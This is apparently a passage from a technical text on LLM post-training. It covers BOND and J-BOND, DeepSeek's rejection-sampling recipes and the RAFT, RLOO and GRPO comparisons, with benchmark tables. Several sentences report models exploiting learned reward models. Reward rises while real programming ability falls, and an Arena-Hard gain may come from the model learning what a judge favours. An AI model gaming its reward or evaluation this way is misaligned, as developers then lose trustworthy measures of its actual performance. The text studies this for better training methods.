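This is also the optimal solution to PPO's objective if the reward is log p(y) and the KL coefficient β is 1/(n − 1), or 0.14 at n = 8. A larger n therefore has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. The reward depends only on an answer's rank, and it drops more for bad answers than it rises for excellent ones. Moving from the median to the top adds 0.69, while falling from the median to the bottom 1% subtracts 3.9. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make reward hacking less likely, but they did not test this.

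### Why imitating the best answer is only half the objective

The KL divergence between a policy π and the best-of-n distribution measures a different mismatch depending on which comes first. The forward divergence, KL(best-of-n ‖ π), is large when the policy rarely produces answers that best-of-n often returns. Minimizing it is the same as fine-tuning on best-of-n answers, as RAFT and Llama 2-Chat did. The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ best-of-n), is large when the policy often produces answers that best-of-n almost never returns.

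The four-answer example shows the difference. The target is best-of-4 from a policy that began with equal probabilities.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 68% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Still writes D often | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Writes almost only A | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.68 | 0.30 |

The policy that still writes D one time in five would score much better than the other under the objective for fine-tuning on winners. That objective doesn't use the policy's own answers, so it penalizes a recurring bad answer only slightly. The backward divergence penalizes that fault more, but it penalizes a loss of variety only slightly.

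BOND minimizes a weighted average of the two:

BOND loss = (1 − w) · KL(best-of-n ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ best-of-n)

The forward part needs only best-of-n answers from the original policy. The backward part needs answers from the current policy, and its gradient is an ordinary reinforcement learning update with log p(y) as the reward. With w = 0, BOND is best-of-n fine-tuning.

Sessa and colleagues compared w = 0, 0.5 and 1 on news summarization, using a T5 model (a small, older Google language model) and a reward model that checks whether the article supports the summary. Training only to imitate the winners produced summaries that ranked clearly lower among the original policy's. The equal mixture's summaries ranked about as high as those from the backward part alone, and the mixture came close to the target by both measures. The pattern held at n = 4, 8 and 16.

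This experiment directly compares best-of-n fine-tuning with an online objective that has the same target and reward model. It covers one narrow task, and the reward model that guided the training also ranked the results. The backward part adds both feedback on bad answers and samples from the current policy, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

### A moving target with two samples

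Sampling with a large n takes a lot of compute, and it magnifies small errors in estimating p(y) because the formula raises p(y) to the power n − 1. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeating the procedure with a small n. Best-of-2 applied to the output of best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4 from the original policy, and ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024. In the summarization test, runs with a fixed n soon stopped improving, while repeated runs with n = 2 or 4 kept gaining reward. Repetition moved the policy further from the original, but at a given distance both kinds of run had about the same reward.

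By the same arithmetic, RAFT's repeated rounds could in principle achieve more than a larger K. If each round had reproduced best-of-32 perfectly, ten rounds would have matched the best of about a quadrillion samples from the original model. In practice, the trained model was still below the original model's best-of-32.

The practical algorithm, J-BOND, needs three answers per prompt at each step. Two come from an anchor, a slowly changing copy of the policy, and one comes from the policy itself. J-BOND then makes two updates at once:

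- It fine-tunes on the better of the anchor's two answers.
- It gives the policy's answer a reward of −2.77 if it scores below both anchor answers and 0 otherwise, then applies a reinforcement learning update with a KL penalty toward the anchor.

A median answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so the figure of −2.77 gives it the correct average of −0.69, the logarithm of one half. J-BOND, which needs no critic, moves the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way toward the policy's after each step (2% in the main experiments). Updating the anchor all at once every 50 steps gave the same reward but moved the policy further from its starting point.

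Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE at four strengths of the KL penalty. J-BOND got more reward than any of the four REINFORCE runs at the same distance from the original model. They did not run PPO, DPO or plain best-of-n fine-tuning on Gemma, and they report this comparison only in the reward model's scores. They count it as an advantage that developers don't have to choose a penalty strength for J-BOND in advance. But its reward and its distance from the original model both keep growing during training, so developers have to decide when to stop instead.

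### From Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 4

Google used J-BOND for Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 beat Mistral's chat model of the same size on safety and instruction following, but the two models differ in far more than the training algorithm.

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation from a large chat model, followed by reinforcement learning based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP. The report does not explain the improvements. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of several policies. Rewards came from running code, from known answers to mathematics problems, and from averaged reward models trained on human feedback.

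The original J-BOND is poorly suited to problems with known answers. If every answer the model gives scores either 0 or 1, a wrong answer gets the negative reward only when both anchor answers are right, which happens 1% of the time on a problem that the anchor solves 10% of the time. When both anchor answers are wrong, J-BOND still fine-tunes on one of them. Google may have changed this for Gemma 3, whose reinforcement learning relied partly on rewards based on known answers.

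The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 89.0 on MATH, compared with 55.6 for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. Google credits its new post-training approach with gains in mathematics, chat and instruction following. But Google also changed the pretraining data and the architecture, and it published no ablations of post-training, so how much BOND contributed to the improvement is unknown.

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model reasons before it answers. The report doesn't mention BOND, so Google may have kept the algorithm, changed it further or replaced it.

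## Rejection sampling from models already trained by reinforcement learning

The released Starling and Gemma models were themselves the output of online training. Since late 2024, several developers have also used such models to generate training data. They train one model with reinforcement learning, sample answers from it, discard the bad ones and fine-tune another model on the rest.

The argument for this order is that best-of-n can only select answers that the model already writes at least occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 16 samples will include a correct solution only 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning can first raise the success rate. Once the model solves the problem half the time, almost every set of 16 contains several correct solutions, so the developer can discard the badly written ones and keep the rest as clean training examples.

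### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3-Base. For the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and ran GRPO on the base model, with 16 attempts at each question. Programs checked the answers and their format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

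R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model learned to write long chains of thought in which it checked and revised its own work. But the chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model remained weak at writing and general questions.

DeepSeek chose GRPO over PPO partly because PPO needs more tuning. In a test on the MATH problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO when λ, the setting that controls how PPO estimates the advantage, was left at its default. With a better λ, PPO nearly matched GRPO. Many published comparisons use PPO's defaults, so they may understate how well it can perform.

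The second model, R1, went through four stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on them. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a much larger figure for this dataset, over 100,000 samples.
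2. **First reinforcement learning stage.** DeepSeek ran GRPO on reasoning problems again, with an added reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
3. **Rejection sampling.** DeepSeek sampled from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 reasoning examples, added about 200,000 others and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. **Second reinforcement learning stage.** DeepSeek ran GRPO on both reasoning problems and general requests.

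So R1's recipe uses rejection sampling twice, first to start reinforcement learning and then between its two stages.

In the third stage, DeepSeek drew several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek-V3 compared an answer with the known solution when a fixed rule could not check it. DeepSeek also removed chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This is a filter rather than best-of-n, because marking answers right or wrong does not rank the correct ones.

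Mathematics and code made up three quarters of the final 804,745 examples, which averaged about 5,400 tokens. The 200,000 non-reasoning examples covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. Many came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3.

### What the second fine-tuning stage changed

DeepSeek published scores for every stage. Of the benchmarks in the table, LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages, and C-Eval consists of Chinese exam questions.

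| Test | R1-Zero | Cold start | First RL | SFT on 800,000 samples | Second RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
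| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| C-Eval | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

The model in the fourth column had no reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek had started again from the base model. On AIME, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, it still matched the model that generated its reasoning data. (The four-point lead on AIME is about one problem in 30.) In the RAFT experiment, fine-tuning on the best answers captured only a little over half the gain from selecting them. R1's task was easier in one respect, since the new model only had to match its source's typical answer, not the best of 32. It also had far more data, with thousands of tokens of worked reasoning in each example.

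DeepSeek does not explain why it went back to the base model. One likely benefit is that the new model does not inherit habits, such as mixing languages, that the filter had removed from the data but that were still in the old model's weights. The drawback is that the new model learns only what the data covers, a problem Meta also had when Llama 2-Chat got worse at rhyming. That may be why the C-Eval score fell by 5.5 points at this stage, before the last stage restored it.

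Rejection sampling probably contributed little to the largest gain, on Aider-Polyglot, which DeepSeek attributes to the added non-reasoning and software-engineering data. DeepSeek reports no ablation that takes the model straight from the first reinforcement learning stage to the second. NVIDIA tried rejection fine-tuning on Llama-Nemotron Super and dropped it for lack of gains.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) comes closer to isolating the value of such samples, though for open-ended writing rather than mathematics. The researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning, sampled answers from it and used them to fine-tune the original model. Fine-tuning on 10,000 of these samples beat fine-tuning on 10,000 standard supervised examples by 2.5 points on average, but did not beat fine-tuning on 100,000 standard examples. The researchers suggest that the samples help partly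 because they are close to what the original model would write, so fine-tuning has to change the model less.

### Why reinforcement learning followed again

The fine-tuned model reasoned well and wrote readably, but its scores on general chat were still modest. DeepSeek used the second reinforcement learning stage mainly to make the model more helpful and less harmful, with reward models scoring its responses to general requests. Its score rose by 25 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 17 on Arena-Hard, but barely changed on AIME.

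Some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from how DeepSeek built its helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the reward model may have learned what that kind of judge rates highly.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The lack of reliable rewards for some tasks is also why DeepSeek used both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can discover reasoning that no annotator would write down, but it needs a reliable reward. For creative writing and open-ended questions, which have no such reward, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples and only a short run of reinforcement learning.

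Rejection sampling is also useful when answers are slow to check. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks because testing solutions takes so long, and it proposed rejection sampling as one remedy. A developer can run slow tests once on a stored set of answers without holding up a training loop.

Creating the supervised data took 5,000 GPU-hours by DeepSeek's count, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero and 41,000 for training R1.

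### Merging specialists

DeepSeek had already sampled from specialist models for DeepSeek-V3, which it released a month before R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that an internal version of R1 gave accurate answers that were too long, badly formatted and full of unnecessary thinking. DeepSeek wanted to keep the accuracy and remove these faults.

DeepSeek therefore trained a separate expert for each domain, such as code or mathematics. The expert first learned from two versions of every problem, one with an ordinary answer and the other with R1's answer and an instruction to reflect and verify. DeepSeek then ran a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning at a high temperature, during which the expert began to combine the two styles even without the instruction. Finally, DeepSeek used rejection sampling on the experts' answers to build supervised data for the general model,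 and trained that model further with GRPO. DeepSeek does not say how it judged the experts' answers or how many it drew per problem.

DeepSeek tested the experts' data on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, against a version trained on short chains of thought.

| Training data | MATH-500 | Average length | LiveCodeBench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chains of thought | 74.6 | 769 | 31.1 | 718 |
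| Experts' answers | 83.2 | 1,510 | 37.4 | 783 |

The model clearly learned from the experts' answers, though they also doubled the length of its responses on mathematics. DeepSeek did not train a model on unfiltered answers from the same experts, so the test does not show what the rejection step added.

*MintAct* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that operates phones, desktop computers, websites and visual tools. The developers trained one specialist per domain with reinforcement learning, had each attempt its domain's tasks, and used a strong vision-language model to select the successful runs. This left about 38,000 runs for phones and 7,000 for the web. They fine-tuned the general model for one pass on a mix drawn equally from the four domains, so each web run counted about five times as much as a phone run. Without this balancing, the model would have learned mostly from the domain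 where successes were easiest to collect. They report improvement in all four domains.

### Transfer to smaller models

Good answers can be used to train any model, including one too small to find those answers itself. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on its 800,000 examples and did no reinforcement learning afterward. It also ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, to test whether this would work as well as fine-tuning on the examples.

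| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

This is strong evidence for imitation at that size, but the two models differed in their source of knowledge as well as their training method. The fine-tuned model learned from a 671-billion-parameter teacher, while the other learned only from its own attempts. DeepSeek adds that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

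*Marathoner* (2026) uses the same method for long agent tasks. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs. *Marathoner* kept the 40,820 successful runs, about a quarter of the total, and fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B on them. Because Kimi K3 attempted each task only once per program, this filter must have removed hard tasks far more often than easy ones, as Meta's strict code filter did for Llama 3.

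### GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4

Other laboratories soon adopted R1's sequence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes Alibaba's Qwen3 recipe as supervised training on long chains of thought, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, a "fusion" stage, and general reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's textbook, Xiaomi's MiMo 7B also followed R1's recipe, but within the Qwen3 family only the larger models did.

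By 2026, some developers had moved rejection sampling earlier in the recipe. In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu describes using it to prepare the first supervised stage. For logic, Zhipu built problems with checkable answers and kept the good solutions. For coding and agent tasks, it ran models in many test environments and improved the data with expert reinforcement learning and rejection sampling. The checks therefore seem to rely mostly on verifiers rather than a learned preference score.

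When a run contains a mistake, Zhipu sometimes keeps the faulty segment in the text but excludes its tokens from the SFT loss. The model learns to write the correction that follows without learning to make the error. Long runs with one bad step and a good recovery can therefore still be used, whereas a filter that accepts or rejects whole answers can't keep the recovery without also training on the mistake.

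After supervised fine-tuning, GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning: reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. Each stage can damage what an earlier one taught. Zhipu repairs the damage at the end with on-policy distillation, using the final models of earlier stages as teachers. The student writes an answer, and each token receives the advantage

Aₜ = log( π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

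If the student gives a token a probability of 20%, the advantage is −3.0 when the teacher gives it 1% and +1.1 when the teacher gives it 60%. Rejection sampling would instead accept or reject a whole answer at once, and that answer would come from the teacher rather than the student.

DeepSeek went further and made distillation its main way of merging specialists. Its spending on reinforcement learning had grown quickly. The R1 project took about 5% as many GPU-hours as the full training of DeepSeek-V3, whereas *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the budget for reinforcement learning at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. For its next generation, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned a specialist for each domain and trained it with GRPO. It then trained one student on its own answers to match more than ten of these teachers, by minimizing

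distillation loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ teacherᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of teacher i. This is the backward divergence from BOND, which penalizes recurring bad answers more heavily than fine-tuning on a teacher's samples does. DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the loss of performance that often comes with averaging weights or training on all tasks at once. It gives no comparison with rejection sampling, and its account of the pipeline does not say whether sampling produced the specialists' supervised data.

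The developer of the Solar Open models made a similar change within six months. In January, *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) described adding successful runs from early reinforcement learning to the supervised data. In July, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) described twelve specialist models combined in a final stage of on-policy distillation.

| Model | Where rejection sampling comes in | Judge of the samples | Final stage | DPO stage |
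|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | After the experts' reinforcement learning | Not stated | GRPO | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | At the cold start and between the two reinforcement learning stages | Rules, or DeepSeek-V3 with the known answer | GRPO | None |
| GLM-5 | In preparing the first supervised stage | Mostly verifiers | On-policy distillation | None |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Not mentioned | – | On-policy distillation | None |

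None of the four recipes still uses DPO. DeepSeek's training software already supported DPO at the time of R1, but the company chose GRPO.

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probability for each token. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities over the entire vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens because estimates from single tokens made training unstable. Rejection sampling needs only finished text, so it works even when the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid service. A weak teacher also does not always limit the result of distillation. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a student that surpassed its teacher, which supervised fine-tuning had degraded.

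A few developers have instead filtered less strictly. *K2-Horizon* (2026) adds supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning for three of the six sizes in its family of open models. The examples came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and the developers used all of them, right or wrong, while the learning rate was constant. They may have judged that failed attempts by strong teachers still contain useful steps, but they report no comparison with filtered data.

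### Does fine-tuning narrow later exploration?

The main objection to so much supervised training between reinforcement learning stages is that it can make a model's attempts too similar. Meta gave this as its reason for lighter fine-tuning in Llama 4. DeepSeek skipped supervised training in R1-Zero for a related reason, arguing that human-written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model benefits from, so imitating them can keep it from finding better strategies.

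R1's scores give this some support. R1-Zero, which had no supervised training, beat the finished R1 on GPQA-Diamond (75.8 to 71.5) and on the 2024 Chinese high school mathematics olympiad (88.1 to 78.8). But R1-Zero was also trained with more than twice as much compute, and R1's reward for using one language slightly lowered performance in a separate test. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

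DeepSeek replies that the objection applies to human reasoning, and that a model should instead imitate reasoning discovered through reinforcement learning. This answers the worry about missing strategies but only partly answers the worry about variety, because imitating another model can also make a model repetitive. R1 kept at least some variety, since it solved 79.8% of AIME problems on an average attempt but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts.

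For *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta limited supervised training to about one pass over each dataset, to keep the model's output varied for the later stages. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), on models for robots, instead changes which problems are selected. It samples several answers to each problem at a high temperature and keeps mainly the problems that the model solves only some of the time. It adds a limited share of easy problems and leaves out those the model never solves. This is meant to prevent an early collapse in variety, since repeating solved problems mostly makes the model more likely to do what it already does.

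For weaker models, too little supervised training may be a greater risk than too much. *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) tested search agents with about 3 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, they generally reached about 12% accuracy, and adding a supervised stage first raised this to over 20%. But the best result, 22.5%, came from a Llama model trained with PPO and no supervised stage.

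DeepSeek saw the same difficulty in its early trials, where models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME with reinforcement learning alone and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics later reached 22.3% on AIME, so size was not the only factor. Heavy imitation is probably riskier for a base model that already solves some hard problems than for one that almost never does.

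## Do discarded answers and fresh samples matter?

Rejection sampling, as in DeepSeek-R1's recipe, trains a model on a stored set of correct answers, while GRPO also learns from wrong answers and keeps sampling new answers during training. Most comparisons change both factors at once, but a few experiments have at least partly separated their effects.

### Where the good answers lie

Discarded answers and fresh samples matter most when the starting model rarely writes the answers that earn a high reward. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* by training language models on two artificial goals. One rewarded the shortest possible answer, which the starting model almost never wrote, and the other rewarded answers of average length, which it wrote very often. For each goal, they trained a reward model on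 comparisons, trained policies against it and measured the true reward.

The experiments varied freshness by changing how many answers the policy wrote before each set of updates. Each update used 64 answers. If the policy wrote 64, every update used answers from the current policy. If it wrote 256, the last of the four updates used answers from a policy three updates old. When the goal was the shortest answer, PPO learned faster and reached a higher true reward with fresher samples, but when the goal was average length, freshness made almost no difference.

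Tajwar and colleagues tested the value of losing answers on fixed preference pairs, so that no method had fresh samples. DPO did much better than imitating the preferred answers when the goal was the shortest answer, and about equally well when the goal was average length. In the cleanest test, a toy problem with ten-token answers, they added a term to best-of-n fine-tuning that lowered the probability of losing answers. This change alone raised the reward substantially, whether or not the best answers were rare.

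The two benefits also add up. On the shortest-answer goal, DPO with fresh pairs beat offline DPO, PPO and the imitation of fresh winners.

Training on fresh samples may provide some of the benefit of training on losing answers. Tajwar and colleagues prove that imitating high-reward answers from the current policy minimizes a form of the backward KL divergence, while imitating answers from a fixed policy minimizes the forward divergence. The backward divergence penalizes recurring bad answers more heavily. Reusing samples too much reduces this advantage. Training twice on each sample improved best-of-n fine-tuning, but further reuse hurt it, because imitating old samples pulls the policy back toward the version that generated them.

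### RLOO against RAFT

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) used learned reward models to test the value of discarded answers. They compared RAFT with RLOO, which uses every answer, weighted by how far its reward is above or below the average reward of the others. Both methods drew the same number of fresh answers per prompt and used the same reward model.

The researchers trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR, a summarization dataset, and both Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with reference answers from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

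| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Pythia | HH-RLHF, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat RAFT in every comparison with equal numbers of samples, by an average of 5.2 points with two samples and 2.4 with four. RLOO with two samples reached a reward similar to or higher than that of RAFT with four, so using every answer roughly halved the number of samples needed.

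RLOO's lead over RAFT with four samples is uncertain. On HH-RLHF with Pythia, RLOO scored 3.9 points higher with two samples than with four, probably by chance, and two of its three leads over RAFT with four samples are smaller than that. RAFT also depends on having many answers to choose from. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two answers averages only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four averages 1.0. The original RAFT experiments used 8 to 32 samples, where the best answer averages 1.4 to 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Nobody has published the same comparison with RLOO using that many samples.

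RAFT with four samples beat DPO in all three columns, but it trained on fresh samples while DPO trained on fixed pairs. The PPO figures are weak evidence because the HH-RLHF run with LLaMA seems to have gone wrong. The PPO model's answers in that run averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO.

Ahmadian and colleagues also found RAFT more sensitive than RLOO to the KL penalty. With a strong penalty, RAFT gained less reward than RLOO and still moved further from the original model. In RLOO the penalty is part of each answer's weight, so it can make an answer less likely, whereas in RAFT it affects only which answer is chosen.

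Noise in the scores also hurt RAFT more than RLOO. Suppose the reward model scores answers A and B from the earlier example at 2.0 and 1.0, and a random error with a standard deviation of 3 is added to each score. RAFT would choose A over B only 59% of the time. RLOO's weights would also fluctuate, but the errors would average out over many prompts, so training would favor A as much on average as it would without noise. The original RAFT paper found the method resistant to noise, but with 32 samples to choose from.

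### RAFT against GRPO

A year later, several of RAFT's original developers tested it on mathematics, with a verifier in place of the reward model (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*). In each iteration, the current policy wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems from a set of about 860,000. RAFT trained only on the correct answers, while GRPO trained on both correct and incorrect ones.

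They also tested RAFT++, a variant that applies PPO's probability ratio and clipping to the correct answers. This corrects for changes in the policy between the first and last update on a batch. Plain Reinforce, which they tested too, gives each correct answer a weight of +1 and each wrong one −1. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
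|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not tested |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ uses only correct answers, yet it scored within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the Llama model. This result depends on the correction, since plain RAFT trailed GRPO by 4.0 and 2.5 points. RAFT++ also beat iterative DPO by 3.5 points, whereas RLHFlow's earlier comparison, which used the same base model and two additional benchmarks, had put DPO ahead.

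RAFT++ finished slightly behind GRPO, although it learned faster at first. Its progress slowed noticeably at around iteration 100, and GRPO then overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the change to falling entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell much more slowly with GRPO. Training only on correct answers concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds, so the model seldom discovers new ones.

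The researchers partly prevented this without using wrong answers by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets the probability of an unlikely token grow more before clipping stops it. On the Llama model, this kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ late in training. Wrong answers therefore seem to be useful partly because they preserve variety.

### What GRPO gains from dropping prompts

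To find out why GRPO outperforms plain Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues added parts of GRPO to Reinforce one at a time. The largest gain came from removing prompts on which all four answers were wrong. Reinforce makes all four answers to such a prompt less likely, with no correct answer to make more likely, while GRPO does not update on the prompt at all. Removing prompts with only correct answers helped little, as did dividing rewards by their standard deviation.

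This would explain why RAFT does so well, since it also learns nothing from a prompt with no correct answer. When prompts whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong were removed, Reinforce scored 56.4 on the Qwen model and 28.5 on the Llama model, the highest averages in the comparison.

One result fits the explanation poorly. Subtracting the group average also gives zero weight to prompts with only wrong answers, yet the version of Reinforce that made only this change earned no more reward than plain Reinforce. The evidence for each component also comes only from training curves for one 3-billion-parameter model. Dropping prompts with only wrong answers clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show that it accounts for all of GRPO's advantage.

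Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, reach a similar conclusion by algebra. If a verifier scores each answer 0 or 1, GRPO gives every correct answer to a prompt the same positive weight and every wrong answer the same negative weight. Without the KL penalty and clipping, GRPO is therefore supervised fine-tuning on fresh samples, with the sign of the loss reversed for wrong answers. Such a method performed about as well as GRPO on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number. But it also trained on the wrong answers, so this result does not show that discarding them is harmless.

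### When training on winners fails

RAFT did worse in a March 2026 test on smaller models. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, trained three models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight answers to each. RAFT cut Qwen2.5-0.5B's average score on five English mathematics benchmarks from 19.8 to 8.7, while GRPO raised it to 25.6. Within 20 steps of RAFT training, the model's answers had shrunk to almost no text.

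The two larger models did not collapse. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, RAFT scored 36.0 and GRPO scored 37.3. On Llama-3.2-1B, RAFT scored 19.0 and GRPO scored 20.1. Carrino and colleagues also ran GRPO with every negative weight set to zero, which is the most direct test of whether discarded answers matter. This version scored 17.0 on the smallest model, 35.7 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.8 on Llama-3.2-1B. All three scores were below those of full GRPO, but the gap on the Llama model was only 0.3 points.

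They conclude that negative feedback is indispensable, a stronger claim than their results for the larger models support. The reward may have contributed to the smallest model's collapse. It gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. If all eight answers to a prompt were wrong, the top-scoring one could be a short, wrong answer in the right format, and RAFT as they describe it would train on that. Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, kept only correct answers. Requiring a minimum score, or skipping prompts with no correct answer, might have prevented the collapse.

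Carrino and colleagues also found that GRPO works at least as well without clipping on most benchmarks, and Ahmadian and colleagues had removed clipping from PPO without harm. But removing clipping from RAFT++ while keeping the probability ratio made its results worse than those of plain RAFT. Clipping may matter more when nothing in the loss pushes an answer's probability down again.

### One draw of samples against constant resampling

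In the comparisons so far, RAFT received new samples throughout training. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) instead tested samples drawn only once, as a developer might do to build a supervised dataset. The October 2026 experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting task. In a typical problem, the model must filter and transform a range of integers in several steps and give a single number, such as the median of those left.

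Rejection-sampling fine-tuning drew 192 answers per problem from the base model, removed incorrect answers and exact duplicates, and trained on the rest for several passes. GRPO drew eight answers at a time from the current policy over 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for each rejection-sampling setup but used a single published recipe for GRPO, so the tuning favored rejection sampling.

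The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed-difficulty problems that the base model had solved in some but not all of eight attempts. On the first two sets, both methods used the same total of 19,200 sampled answers. The table shows accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three runs. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference in points |
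|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

With greedy decoding, rejection sampling barely changed the base model's accuracy, so the gap between it and GRPO is about as large as GRPO's whole improvement. With answers sampled at temperature 1.0, rejection sampling raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. But a control run of GRPO that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. Much of what the model learned from its correct samples may therefore have been to finish and state an answer.

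GRPO gained most on hard problems, which the base model had solved at most once in eight attempts. These problems accounted for 85% of GRPO's improvement when it trained on the mixed set, 76% on the sometimes-solved set and 56% on the easy set. On the 100 hard test problems, the base model scored 29%, the rejection-sampling models scored between 23% and 30%, and GRPO trained on the mixed set scored 58%.

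These problems were hard for the base model, but given 64 attempts, it solved 98% of a 100-problem test subset at least once, slightly more than any GRPO model did. GRPO made rare successes frequent, and Tajwar and colleagues would expect fresh samples and losing answers to matter most in such cases.

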